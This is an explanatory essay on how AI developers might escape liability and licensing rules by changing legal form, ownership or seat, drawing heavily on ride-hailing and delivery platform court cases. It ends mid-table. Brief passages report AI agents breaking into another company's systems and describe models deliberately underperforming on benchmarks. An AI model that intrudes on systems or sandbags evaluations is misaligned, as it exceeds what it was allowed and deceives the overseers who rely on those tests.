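# How AI developers might escape liability and licensing rules through their choice of organisational form

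## What it means to escape a rule through organisational form

Organisational arbitrage means changing an organisation's legal form, ownership or place of establishment, while continuing its activity, so that a legal rule stops applying to it or costs it less. Shipowners have done this for generations by putting each vessel into a separate company under a foreign flag. AI developers could make similar changes, and governments now writing rules for AI have to decide whom those rules will bind. There is little record so far of AI developers restructuring for this purpose, and most scholarship on the subject is prediction.

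### Paying for harm and asking permission

A liability rule makes someone pay for harm after it has happened, while a licensing rule requires permission, registration or specified safeguards before an activity may begin or continue.

The basic liability rule in most legal systems is negligence. A person who has suffered harm must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have taken, and thereby caused the harm. Suppose a company releases an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself) and the agent deletes a hospital's records. The hospital would have to show what tests a careful developer would have run, that this developer ran fewer, and that the missing tests would have caught the fault. This would be hard to prove because even the developer cannot fully explain the agent's behaviour.

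Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays if its product was defective and the defect caused harm, even if the manufacturer was careful. (The distinction from negligence is less clear in American cases about a product's design, because courts often ask whether a safer design was reasonably available.) EU consumers have had a claim of this kind since 1985, under rules that the Union updated in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Whether a chatbot counts as a product is a newer question. In *Garcia v. Character.AI* a US court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead, and UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* places the case among several that point the same way. It also names two difficulties: a model can change after release, so there may be no fixed design to judge, and the developer, the data suppliers, the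 business that deploys the model and its users may all have contributed to the result.

Liability also affects what firms do before anything goes wrong. A company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to look and test for risks before release, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues. But the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, observes that liability does too little to deter people who already know they are breaking the law. It also does little to deter a firm with nothing to lose.

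Those limits are part of the argument for licensing rules. In the strict sense, a licensing rule forbids an activity until an official approves it, as when a drug company needs approval before it sells a new medicine. The term also covers lighter duties to register, publish a safety plan, keep documents and report accidents.

Liability and licensing rules apply to persons, which in law include companies, foundations, universities and any other entity that can own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. In many countries, anyone can set up a company in a few days for a small fee, and one owner can hold hundreds of them. If a company fails, limited liability means that its owners lose what they invested but keep their other property. This encourages investment, since few people would buy shares if a lawsuit against the company could cost them their house. It also means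 that whoever chooses which legal person will carry out an activity has some say in who will be liable for any harm and whose money will pay for it.

### Four conditions for a liability rule

A liability rule makes someone pay only if four conditions hold. A defendant must fill the role that the rule names, the victim must be able to identify that defendant, a court must be able to bind them, and they must be able to pay. AI offers an example of each condition failing.

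An organisation can escape a rule by not filling the role the rule names. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in 2025, defines "developer" broadly. *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, describes a developer as a person who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a covered product. A statute that named only the "seller" would cover far fewer people. A group that gives its model away may have sold nothing, in which case anyone the model harms would have no one to sue under that statute, even if they knew who made it.

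*Identification.* Somebody using a pseudonym uploads a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. A criminal then uses the model to empty bank accounts. The uploader fits almost any definition of a developer, but the bank doesn't know whom to sue.

A developer can put itself beyond the reach of foreign courts by keeping its staff, servers and bank accounts in a country that does not enforce their judgments. It can then lose a case elsewhere and keep operating. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, but this would not help a court reach assets held abroad.

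A company can escape liability in practice by having too few assets to pay the damages it owes. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. For example, a corporate group might put a risky model into a subsidiary that owns €1 million and rents everything else from its parent. If the model causes €1 billion of damage, victims who win in court would collect only 0.1% of their losses. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) describes a partial remedy in the AI LEAD Act. A deployer, a business that uses the AI product, can ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer is available and solvent. If the developer is unavailable or insolvent, the victim may still be able to pursue the deployer.

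Like liability rules, licensing rules must name a role, and an official must be able to find and bind whoever fills it. Ability to pay matters less for licensing, because a regulator can refuse permission or order a model off the market, although a fine has no force against a company with no assets. Licensing rules also tend to have thresholds and exemptions, so a firm may escape them by staying under a threshold or qualifying for an exemption.

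### The law in late 2026

In the European Union, much of the dispute is over whether to revive a proposed directive on AI liability. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). When the European Parliament debated AI governance on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members wanted the directive back. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, was already a full rulebook. Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments for the deadlock and said that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive covered part of the ground, according to Soares's *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (2026). The main issue is whether victims can get compensation.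 The Commission's AI Office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). But Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, objects that a firm can be fined while its victim gets nothing, and that victims who sue still struggle to prove fault and causation.

US lawmakers were still drafting AI liability rules in October 2026. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), from Roll Call, reports that Senator Josh Hawley then announced a bill to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced it by 1 October, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models'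 actions, lawmakers say*. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, and at Hawley's hearing the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability. A week later Representative Lori Trahan released a draft "CLAIM Act" that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. But most Republicans at the hearing put competition with China first, and a 2025 bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis would shield developers from some civil suits if they published their models' design specifications, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025). Meanwhile, claimants are using older law. An advocacy group has sued OpenAI over the break-in under California's computer-access statute, though Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI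 Hack*, notes that it wants an injunction and no damages.

Neither the EU nor the United States had adopted a true licence for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, by autumn 2026. The AI Act places duties on their developers but does not require approval before release, and neither do the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. A US bill of 2025 would require developers to submit models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment, according to Reason (2025). In September 2026 Senate negotiators were discussing a milder combination of a duty to design against catastrophic risks and a government power to block some releases through the federal courts, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The same draft would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate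 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Older powers can already work like a licence. Representative Ted Lieu says that the Commerce Department used export-control authority to restrict access to two Anthropic models, in a statement from his office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. China's interim measures of 2023 came closer to a licence than either Western system, with a security assessment and a filing for many generative AI services offered to the public, but they do not regulate model training.

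### What arbitrage is not

The legal scholar Victor Fleischer defined "regulatory arbitrage" as structuring a deal to exploit a gap between the deal's economic substance and how regulators treat it (quoted in Barry and Pollman 2016, *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*). Organisational arbitrage applies the same idea to the organisation itself. The firm continues its work but changes who owns what, which entity does the work or where that entity has its seat.

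Escaping a rule through organisational form differs from evading it, which is unlawful. A developer that transfers a model to a new subsidiary and tells the regulator has changed the facts to which the rule applies, while one that keeps the model and files papers naming a sham owner has lied about those facts. In practice the two can be hard to distinguish, and a court may not decide which one occurred until years later.

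Barry and Pollman coined "regulatory entrepreneurship" for a different strategy, going into a business whose plan depends largely on changing the law. Their clearest example is Tesla. Many US states required carmakers to sell through independent dealers rather than directly to customers. Tesla's founders decided from the start that direct sales were essential, so the company lobbied state by state to change those laws. To practise arbitrage instead, Tesla might have set up dealers that were independent on paper but under its control. In Barry and Pollman's account, regulatory entrepreneurs operate in legal grey areas or break the law while they wait for it to change, try to grow too big to ban, and mobilise their customers as a political force.

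Arbitrageurs need none of this, because their plan works best when the law stays as it is and few people notice. A company can pursue both strategies at once, as Uber did. For either strategy, it matters that, as Barry and Pollman point out, it makes little difference to a firm whether a legislature repeals a rule or a regulator credibly promises not to enforce it.

Technical gaming changes the product rather than the organisation. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A developer could stop training just below that threshold, or it could train a large model and then distil it, using its outputs to train a smaller model that performs nearly as well. Technical gaming and organisational escape overlap when developers spread the training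 of one model over many computers with many owners, because that can obscure both how much computation went into the model and who made it.

### The taxonomy of avoision

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) give the fullest catalogue of such conduct under an AI law in *Red Teaming AI Policy*. They borrow the word "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, for behaviour that defeats a law's purpose without breaking the law. They include a strategy only if it complies with the letter of the AI Act, runs contrary to the Act's intent in some way, and makes economic sense, for example because it costs less than compliance. They sort the strategies into three tiers by how much of the Act still applies to the firm afterwards.

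A firm that succeeds in the first tier, *scope*, escapes the Act entirely. Since the Act covers "AI systems" that run on machines with some autonomy, a firm might add a human reviewer and describe the whole as human work assisted by software. Yew and colleagues argue that the reviewer adds little safety, because people tend to over-rely on a machine's advice. The firm might also wrap the model in ordinary rule-based software and call the result traditional programming, which they call "reverse AI-washing". Or it might loosen the tie between the AI system and the EU market while still earning money there.

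In the second tier, *exemptions*, the firm accepts that the Act covers its kind of activity but claims an exemption. The Act exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research, and it frees many open-source releases from some or all duties. A company could relabel commercial work as research, or publish a model under terms that are open in name only.

The third tier, *categories*, only reduces a firm's duties. The Act sorts AI by type, degree of risk and the role of whoever handles it, and the heaviest duties fall on the "provider", which develops a model or system (or has it developed) and places it on the market under its own name. A firm that sells AI for schools, a high-risk use, might present the product as a general-purpose model that can also be used for teaching. A provider might define its system's intended purpose very narrowly, so that a customer who uses it for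 anything wider becomes the provider instead. Yew and colleagues compare this with a dispute under EU data protection law, in which Microsoft argued that the duty to inform students about the data fell on the school, as the data's "controller".

Because the Act is new, the paper reports "little documentation of avoision in the wild" and draws on precedents from other fields. When the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to obtain similar plants that fell outside the definition. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck under environmental rules, imported it as a passenger car because the tax was lower, and then removed the rear seats. These examples illustrate the use of scope, exemptions and categories respectively, but they all concern a change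 in a product or its label. None shows anyone changing legal form, so they are weak evidence for organisational arbitrage in particular.

Two of the paper's criteria are also harder to apply than they look. The AI Act is meant both to protect people from harm and to promote innovation. A company that publishes a capable model to claim the open-source exemption may promote innovation while weakening that protection, so whether it acts "contrary to intent" depends on which aim one weighs more. One of the paper's examples also seems to fail the test of lawfulness. The paper compares models that deliberately underperform on benchmarks to Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which cut a car's emissions only during testing, but Volkswagen's conduct was a crime. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that courts have yet to interpret the Act and may find some of the strategies implausible. They add that loopholes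 may be unavoidable in written law, and that exploiting one sometimes yields a socially useful invention.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that AI developers could escape rules through their choice of form rests on four premises, and it needs all of them.

1. The rule attaches to a form, a role or a place, and not to the conduct itself.
2. The developer can change that form for less than it would cost to comply.
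3. The activity and its rewards survive the change.
4. Courts and regulators do not look through the new form to what lies behind it.

The first premise can be checked by reading the law's text. A duty on "companies" might not cover a foundation or a loose network of volunteers, while a duty on "whoever trains the model" is harder to avoid by choosing a different organisational form.

The second and fourth premises belong together, and some simple algebra shows how. Let C be the cost of complying and K the cost of restructuring, including lawyers, lost tax advantages and investors who walk away. Let p be the probability that an authority looks through the new form. In that event the developer has to bear C after all, plus a penalty F. For a developer that cares only about expected cost, restructuring pays when

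K + p(C + F) < C, or equivalently p < (C − K) / (C + F).

The first example is a licensing rule. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that making an AI system comply with the AI Act can cost as much as €400,000. Suppose restructuring costs €100,000 and the penalty is €15 million, the fixed ceiling the Act sets for most breaches. Large firms can face more, because the ceiling rises with turnover. With these figures, restructuring pays only if the chance of being caught is below about 1.9 per cent, and few legal advisers could promise that for a flimsy scheme. Heavy fines therefore push firms towards arrangements that comply with the letter of the law, as Yew and colleagues also infer from the Act's penalties.

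The calculation is very different for a liability rule. C is now the damages the developer expects to pay, and F is often close to zero, because a court that disregards the arrangement usually orders the damages the developer would have owed anyway. With expected damages of €10 million and a restructuring cost of €1 million, the attempt is worthwhile unless the chance of failure exceeds 90 per cent. Punitive damages, criminal charges or a ruined reputation would change the result. Without them, a developer has much less to lose by trying to escape a liability rule than a fine, and even a court that usually disregards such arrangements may not deter it.

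The third premise gets too little attention. Training a frontier model takes enormous sums of money, scarce chips and staff who have other offers. Investors want an entity they can own shares in, and cloud providers and large customers want one they can hold to a contract. If there is no entity for a claimant to sue, there may also be none for a lender to lend to. A small team that adapts an existing model needs far less money, hardware and outside support, so the premise may hold for that team but fail for a leading laboratory.

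### Two hard cases

A developer can benefit from an exemption for its organisational form without engaging in organisational arbitrage. For example, a laboratory might become a nonprofit before any AI rule exists, as OpenAI did in 2015, and benefit years later when a legislature passes a rule that exempts nonprofits. A person injured by its model is as badly off as if the founders had planned this, but the laboratory changed nothing and had no rule to escape when it chose its form. If the laboratory later moves its riskiest project from an affiliated company into the nonprofit because of the exemption, that is arbitrage, however old the nonprofit is.

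In the awkward case between these two, the laboratory had planned to become an ordinary company but drops the plan once it sees what the exemption is worth. The rule has shaped its form, but an outsider can see no change. The definition excludes this case, which is a drawback because the legislator faces the same problem. But including it would mean guessing what founders privately intended, since nonprofit status has many attractions unrelated to lawsuits, such as tax relief and a public mission.

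A firm that dislikes the AI Act can avoid it by staying out of the EU entirely, selling nothing there, blocking European users and forgoing the revenue. The activity that the Act governs then stops in the place where the Act applies, and the people it protects are no longer exposed to the product. Europeans may regret losing the service, but they can hardly complain that the firm tricked them.

Yew and colleagues describe a firm that wants the same legal position while keeping its European revenue. A recruitment company, for example, might move its screening model and the unit that runs it to a country outside the EU. The model scores applicants, an employee there uses the scores to draw up a shortlist, and only the shortlist goes to an employer in Paris. The Act applies to foreign providers where a system's output "is used in the Union", but the company would argue that the employer receives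 a human decision, not AI output. The company keeps both the activity and its rewards after the move, so this is arbitrage by place of establishment.

It might well fail. A recital to the Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, extends the law to output "intended to be used in the Union" to prevent circumvention. An American court has already rejected a similar argument about location. Google argued that Illinois's biometric privacy law did not apply because the relevant conduct had taken place on remote servers. The judge refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address.

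## Ride-hailing companies that said they were not transport companies

Since about 2010, Uber, Lyft and later delivery apps have sold rides and meals in hundreds of cities while insisting that they sell only software. Taxi associations, drivers, unions and tax authorities have repeatedly challenged that description, and the results are the best available evidence of how long a company can avoid a rule by redescribing itself. These companies mostly changed their contracts rather than their corporate form, so they are a borderline case of organisational arbitrage. But judges had to decide how far the law should accept a company's own account of its role, and any case about organisational form raises the same question.

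### The claim, step by step

Drivers own or rent their cars and decide when to work. The company therefore describes each trip as a contract in which the driver sells a ride to the passenger, and says it charges a fee for introducing them and handling the payment.

If that description is right, several rules do not apply to the company. Taxi licensing binds whoever provides the rides, which would be the driver. Kang (2024), in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking*, recounts how Uber and Lyft said that they only brokered rides. They therefore operated without medallions (the expensive permits that limit the number of cabs in a city), the minimum insurance that taxis must carry or fingerprinting of their drivers. Employer duties such as paying the minimum wage do not apply either, because a self-employed driver has no employer. A pedestrian hit by a careless driver has to claim against the driver, who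 may own little besides the car, though special insurance rules later narrowed this gap.

Uber's British contracts, described in the UK Supreme Court's *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021), presented its drivers as the transport providers. Uber BV, a Dutch company, owned the rights in the app and signed an agreement with each driver. Its subsidiary Uber London held the licence to take bookings in the capital. The drivers' agreement was addressed to "an independent company in the business of providing transportation services", although nearly everyone who accepted it was an individual with one car. It stated that each trip created a direct legal relationship between driver and passenger, to which no Uber company was a party. Passengers accepted separate terms, under which Uber London took their bookings only as the driver's agent. Uber BV collected the fare, kept a fee (20 per cent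 for the two drivers whose cases the courts examined) and paid the driver the rest. The app also produced an invoice from the driver to the passenger, which the passenger never saw.

The Dutch company was also useful because EU law lets a firm established in one member state offer online services in the others. Those states can restrict the services only on narrow grounds and after notifying the European Commission. A firm operating from the Netherlands could therefore argue that Barcelona had no right to demand a taxi licence from it.

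Uber could still be taken to court despite its Dutch seat. Worker Info Exchange International has filed a collective action over Uber's pay-setting system on behalf of drivers in seven European countries, including the United Kingdom. It chose the Amsterdam District Court because Uber BV has its seat in the Netherlands, according to *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026). Using one contracting company for a whole continent also gives claimants a single defendant to sue.

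### "Decisive influence": Uber and Airbnb before the EU court

Élite Taxi, an association of Barcelona taxi drivers, sued Uber's Spanish subsidiary for unfair competition in 2014. Neither the company nor its drivers, who were non-professionals using their own cars, held the licences that local law required. The Spanish judge asked the EU's top court whether Uber provided transport or an "information society service", the EU's term for a paid service supplied online at a customer's request. The answer would determine whether Spain could require a licence.

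In *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), the European Court of Justice held that Uber's app was part of a larger service whose main component was transport, and that each member state could regulate it as such. The court agreed with Uber that putting a driver in touch with a passenger is in principle a separate service from driving, and that an app that did only this would normally count as an information society service. But it found that Uber's drivers would not have offered rides without the app, and passengers would not have used them. Uber also had "decisive influence" over the conditions of the ride. It set at least the maximum fare, took the passenger's money before paying the driver, and controlled the quality of cars and the conduct of drivers closely enough to exclude some of them. The judgment did not require any state to regulate Uber as a transport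 service, and it left open whether Uber employed its drivers.

Airbnb made a similar argument two years later and won, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *France cannot require Airbnb to hold an estate agent's professional licence* (2019) explains. A French trade association had complained that Airbnb Ireland, which runs the home-rental platform, was acting as an estate agent without a licence. The court disagreed for three reasons. First, Airbnb mainly offered a tool for presenting and finding places to stay, which is useful apart from any single booking. Second, hosts and guests had many other ways to find each other, some of them long-standing. Third, nothing suggested that Airbnb set or capped the rent, and it had no decisive influence over the price or over which hosts and homes appeared on the platform.

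Airbnb was based in Ireland, and France had never notified the Commission of its licensing requirement, so France could not enforce the requirement against an online service from another member state. Airbnb could make this argument only because the court had already accepted that it was an intermediary.

Under the two rulings, a platform can stay outside a licensing rule by letting suppliers set their own prices and letting customers choose among them. Airbnb already worked that way, but Uber would have had to give up the uniform price and automatic matching that made people want to use it. A functional test is hard to escape when a company's product depends on the control that triggers the test.

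### Uber v Aslam

British law has a category of "workers", between employees and the fully self-employed, who are entitled to the minimum wage and paid leave. Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, two London drivers, said they were workers of Uber London. Uber replied that they worked for their passengers, as the contracts stated. An employment tribunal sided with the drivers after a hearing in 2016, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the tribunal's decision in February 2021.

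Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, thought the claim that Uber London was the drivers' booking agent would have failed even under ordinary contract law, because an agent needs authority from the person it represents. Uber had divided its business between a Dutch company, Uber BV, and Uber London to support the claim. As a result, the drivers had signed only with Uber BV, and nothing in that agreement authorised Uber London to make contracts for them. Uber London's terms with passengers did describe it as the drivers' agent, but a company cannot become someone's agent by telling a third party that it is one.

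Licensing law added to Uber's difficulties. Accepting private hire bookings in London without an operator's licence is a crime, and only Uber London had one. Uber's position that drivers accepted the bookings themselves helped it against another rule, but it apparently meant that each driver was committing this crime.

Lord Leggatt then gave a broader reason not to start from the written contract. Parliament created the right to a minimum wage because employers can usually dictate the terms on which people work. If courts started from the contract, an employer could use that power to exempt itself from the statute. The relevant laws also void any term meant to exclude them. The Supreme Court treated the clauses denying that Uber directed its drivers as such terms and disregarded them.

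The court looked instead at who controlled the work, and emphasised five things. Uber set the fare, so drivers could not charge more, and any discount came out of their own earnings. Uber dictated the contract terms. It limited drivers' freedom to refuse trips by hiding the destination until pick-up and by logging them off for ten minutes if they declined too many. It controlled how they did the work through approved car models, suggested routes and passenger ratings. Drivers whose average rating stayed below 4.4 out of 5 could lose their accounts. Finally, it kept drivers and passengers from exchanging contact details, so drivers could not build up their own customers. Drivers who wanted to earn more could do little except work longer hours.

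Uber had relied on an earlier case in which the Supreme Court began with the contracts and accepted that a website selling hotel rooms was only an agent. Lord Leggatt distinguished that case because hotels set their own prices and compete on quality. He added that it concerned value added tax (VAT), where EU law generally lets businesses choose the structure that minimises their tax, short of abuse. A contract that fails to avoid a labour law can therefore still succeed in avoiding a tax, a distinction that later helped Uber.

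A company can delay a ruling with an argument that it eventually loses. Uber London had held its licence since May 2012, almost nine years before the final ruling. Kang points out that a company's popularity may restrain elected officials but does not stop private parties from suing. Delay, however, can defeat their claims. In October 2026 the High Court rejected a £340 million claim by 13,000 London black-cab drivers because they had sued too late (Koopman, 2026, *Uber beats London cabbies in £340m court battle*).

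### California's ABC test and Proposition 22

California's courts reached a stricter rule through a delivery company called Dynamex. It had treated its drivers as employees until 2004 and then converted them all to independent contractors, although they went on delivering parcels. This is about as clean an example of arbitrage as the field offers. In *Dynamex Operations West v. Superior Court* (2018), the California Supreme Court adopted the "ABC test" for the state's rules on wages and hours. A worker counts as an employee unless the hiring business proves all three of these things:

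- **A.** The worker is free from the business's control and direction in doing the work, both under the contract and in fact.
- **B.** The work falls outside the usual course of the hiring business.
- **C.** The worker customarily runs an independently established trade, occupation or business of the same kind as the work done for the hirer.

This is a rebuttable presumption. Unlike the British approach, it puts the burden of proof on the business and requires the business to succeed on every part. A company can respond to a control test by loosening its control over drivers, but under Part B it will struggle to show that driving is outside the usual course of a business that sells rides. The state legislature wrote the test into a statute, known as AB5, which took effect in January 2020 and extended the test to more areas of employment law.

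Uber and Lyft kept their drivers as contractors and argued that their usual business was technology. A San Francisco judge rejected this in August 2020 and ordered both companies to comply with AB5, and an appeal court upheld the order that October. By then the companies had put Proposition 22 on the ballot. The measure, which they wrote with the delivery apps, declared app-based drivers to be independent contractors as long as the company did not set their hours, require them to accept particular jobs or stop them from working for rivals. In return it promised some benefits, including at least 120 per cent of the minimum wage, though only for the time between accepting a job and finishing it. The companies spent more than $200 million on the campaign, a record for a California ballot measure at the time, and won about 59 per cent of the vote.

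A union and several drivers challenged the measure on a narrow constitutional ground. California's constitution gives the legislature unlimited power to create a workers' compensation system, and they argued that voters could not remove a group of workers from that system. In *Castellanos v. State of California* (2024), the state's Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that voters may also legislate on the subject. The judges did not revisit whether the drivers would pass the ABC test.

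Proposition 22 is therefore weak evidence that companies can escape a rule by redescribing themselves. The ride-hailing companies had argued in court that the rule did not cover them, and had lost. They saved their business model through regulatory entrepreneurship, an open campaign to change the law. They evidently expected employing their drivers to cost more than $200 million, and few firms with less money at stake could afford such a campaign.

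### A clause that held, and a model that came back

Deliveroo riders in part of north London wanted a union to bargain for them. While the union's application was pending, the company issued a new contract that let riders send someone else in their place. In *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that the riders were not in the kind of employment relationship that human rights law requires for a right to collective bargaining. Their almost unlimited right to use a substitute was a major reason, because employees are normally expected to do the work themselves.

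In an earlier case about car cleaners, the same court had ignored a substitution clause because it did not match how the cleaners really worked. The tribunal in the Deliveroo case found the clause genuine. Few riders used it, but some did, and the company did not police them. Deliveroo won because it had given up some real control over who made its deliveries. This also let people with no right to work in Britain rent riders' accounts. Under pressure from the government, Deliveroo started registering and checking substitutes in 2024, which reduced the freedom for riders that had won it the case.

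Uber has changed its contracts in England twice. In *Aslam*, Lord Leggatt doubted, without deciding the point, that a London operator could lawfully act only as an agent. Later in 2021 the High Court declared that London operators must contract with passengers as principal, meaning that the operator itself promises the ride. Uber moved to that model in London and elsewhere in March 2022, but many competitors outside the capital remained agents. This put Uber at a disadvantage, because a principal generally owes VAT on the full fare and an agent only on its fee. Uber, which had denied for years that it provided transport, went to court to argue that every operator had to contract as principal. Tax Adviser's *Private hire operators* treats the resulting case as important for VAT.

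In *D.E.L.T.A. Merseyside Limited and another v Uber Britannia Limited* (2025), Uber argued that private hire operators must themselves contract with passengers to provide the journey. The UK Supreme Court rejected the argument because it found no such requirement in the 1976 statute that governs private hire outside London and Plymouth. Operators had long used several models, and Lord Briggs wrote that only clear words in the statute could take away their freedom to choose between them.

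Section 56(1) of the same statute treats every contract for the hire of a licensed vehicle as made with the operator who accepted the booking, regardless of the paperwork, so an operator that calls itself an agent still owes the passenger the ride. But the section applies only once somebody has made a hire contract. If the operator merely promises to look for a driver and none arrives, no such contract exists. Lord Briggs took this gap seriously, giving the example of a woman left alone on a dark night, but he did not think it justified reading a ban into the statute.

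Uber soon had a tax reason to want the freedom it had tried to abolish. Large app-based operators had been using a VAT scheme designed for tour companies, which taxed only their margin, typically at an effective rate of 4 per cent. The government ended this on 2 January 2026 and expected to collect £700 million a year, according to its announcement, *Black cabs backed with fairer tax system* (2026). The announcement named operators in London and said that smaller firms elsewhere, whose passengers book directly with drivers, would be unaffected.

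Uber then became an agent again outside London. City AM's *Uber drivers plot exodus as platform swerves 'taxi tax'* reports that VAT now falls only on Uber's service fee there, and that most drivers earn less than the £90,000 a year at which they would have to register for the tax. Suppose a fare is £20 before VAT and Uber's fee is 20 per cent of it, or £4. A principal would owe £4 in VAT and an agent would owe 80 pence, or 4 per cent of the fare, so the new contract restores roughly the rate that the government had just abolished.

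In Uber's defence, its UK general manager, Andrew Brem, told TaxiPoint, a trade news site, that almost every operator outside London is an agent and that Uber was falling in line with the industry and with government rules. The company also says the switch keeps fares down, in line with government policy. Nothing suggests that the arrangement is unlawful. But the government had expected to spare small firms, and it relied on a distinction in contractual form, so a large firm could get the same treatment by changing its terms. The switch does not necessarily deprive drivers of their rights as workers, because *Aslam* requires tribunals to look behind the contract, though the part of its reasoning that rested on London's licensing law would not help drivers elsewhere.

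### Spain's rider law and the EU presumption

Glovo, a delivery company from Barcelona, resisted treating its riders as employees for longer than most. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in September 2020 that one of its riders was an employee. The following year the government issued the "rider law", which presumes that people who deliver goods for a digital platform are employees if the platform directs their work through an algorithm. Just Eat hired riders and Deliveroo left the country. Glovo kept most of its riders self-employed, but changed its app to give them more say over when they worked and what they charged. It kept this model even after labour inspectors fined it €79 million in September 2022 and a further €57 million in January 2023.

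In December 2024 Glovo announced that it would employ its riders in Spain. Its owner, Delivery Hero, expected the change to reduce its 2025 earnings by about €100 million. Glovo's co-founder Oscar Pierre was due before a Barcelona judge the next day in a criminal investigation into the company's labour practices. Two years earlier, Spain had amended its criminal code to punish employers who persist in such practices after an official sanction. Glovo said it wanted to avoid further legal uncertainty. The timing suggests that the risk of personal criminal liability led it to change when large fines had not, although the fines and back payments were also mounting.

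The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, extends a presumption of employment to every kind of platform work, including work done entirely online. It operates in stages:

1. A worker, or someone acting for the worker, points to facts that indicate direction and control by the platform.
2. If national law, read in the light of EU case law, treats those facts as signs of employment, the law presumes that the worker is an employee.
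3. The platform can rebut the presumption, but it bears the burden of proof.

Under the directive, how the work is done in practice counts for more than how the contract describes the relationship, and the relevant facts include the use of software to assign or monitor work. A platform could try to avoid the rules by putting another company between itself and the worker, so the directive requires that people who work through such intermediaries have the same protection as those who contract with the platform directly. Member states may need to make the platform and the intermediary jointly and severally liable.

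The presumption is weaker than California's ABC test, because the worker has to show signs of control before the burden of proof shifts. The Commission's first draft listed five signs and required any two of them, but governments could not agree on a common list and left the threshold to each country. National authorities also do not have to apply the presumption in tax, criminal or social security cases.

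Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Spain, Portugal and Belgium already had presumptions of their own. If a state is late, a driver cannot invoke the directive directly against a platform, because an EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. In the meantime, a platform may face quite different tests in different member states.

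### What carries over to AI

Nelson (2025), in *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative*, presents ride-hailing as a cautionary tale for AI policy. She argues that ride-hailing companies deliberately created the gap between the law and their business, rather than technology simply moving faster than the law, and that AI companies are similarly trying to set the terms of their own governance. Her evidence about AI consists largely of disputes over training data, copyright and competition, in which claimants accuse well-known companies of breaking ordinary rules. These disputes show that AI firms resist regulation, but not that any firm has changed its organisational form or contractual role to do so.

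*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit she mentions, comes closer. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants, and the claimants want the court to treat it as an "employer" under discrimination law. Workday answers that its customers do the hiring. This is the same as the booking-agent argument, in which the company supplies a tool and somebody else makes the decision that the law regulates. In 2024 a federal judge nevertheless let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as its customers' agent.

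*Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (Biber, Light and colleagues, 2017) offers an explanation that does not depend on bad faith. Every regulatory programme has to assume some form of organisation, because officials need a unit to license and inspect. Fire inspectors can much more easily arrange to visit a 500-room hotel with full-time staff than a homeowner who rents out a bedroom ten days a year. The paper distinguishes "end-runs", in which a firm exploits an ambiguous law, from "gaps", where lawmakers never anticipated the new business. Its default remedy is "organizational neutrality", under which rules favour no form of business over another. AI laws written for a company with staff, money and a compliance office could produce both end-runs and gaps, and a regulator would have trouble telling them apart.

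The comparison has limits even for AI companies that closely resemble Uber. Of the four conditions that a liability rule needs, Uber contested only the first, that the defendant fill the role the rule names. Everyone knew who Uber was, courts could bind it, and it could pay, so its history is of little use for predicting what happens with developers who are anonymous, abroad or insolvent. Uber also had public sympathy that an AI developer may lack. As Kang notes, taxi rules had arguably protected existing firms from competition, so passengers gained when Uber ignored them, whereas a bystander injured by an AI system gains nothing when the developer escapes liability.

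Contracts also have different effects in the two industries. Uber could present its terms to every driver and passenger, but many victims of an AI system will have signed nothing, and a contract between a developer and its customer cannot take away their right to sue. But courts will usually uphold an agreement between two businesses about who bears a loss. In *Aslam*, the court set the written terms aside because Parliament had meant to protect workers who could not bargain. A hospital chain buying an AI system would struggle to claim the same protection.

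The most fundamental difference is control after release. The EU court's reasoning about Uber and Airbnb roughly illustrates this difference, though no court has yet applied that reasoning to an AI developer.

| | Uber | Airbnb | AI model on the developer's servers | Published AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
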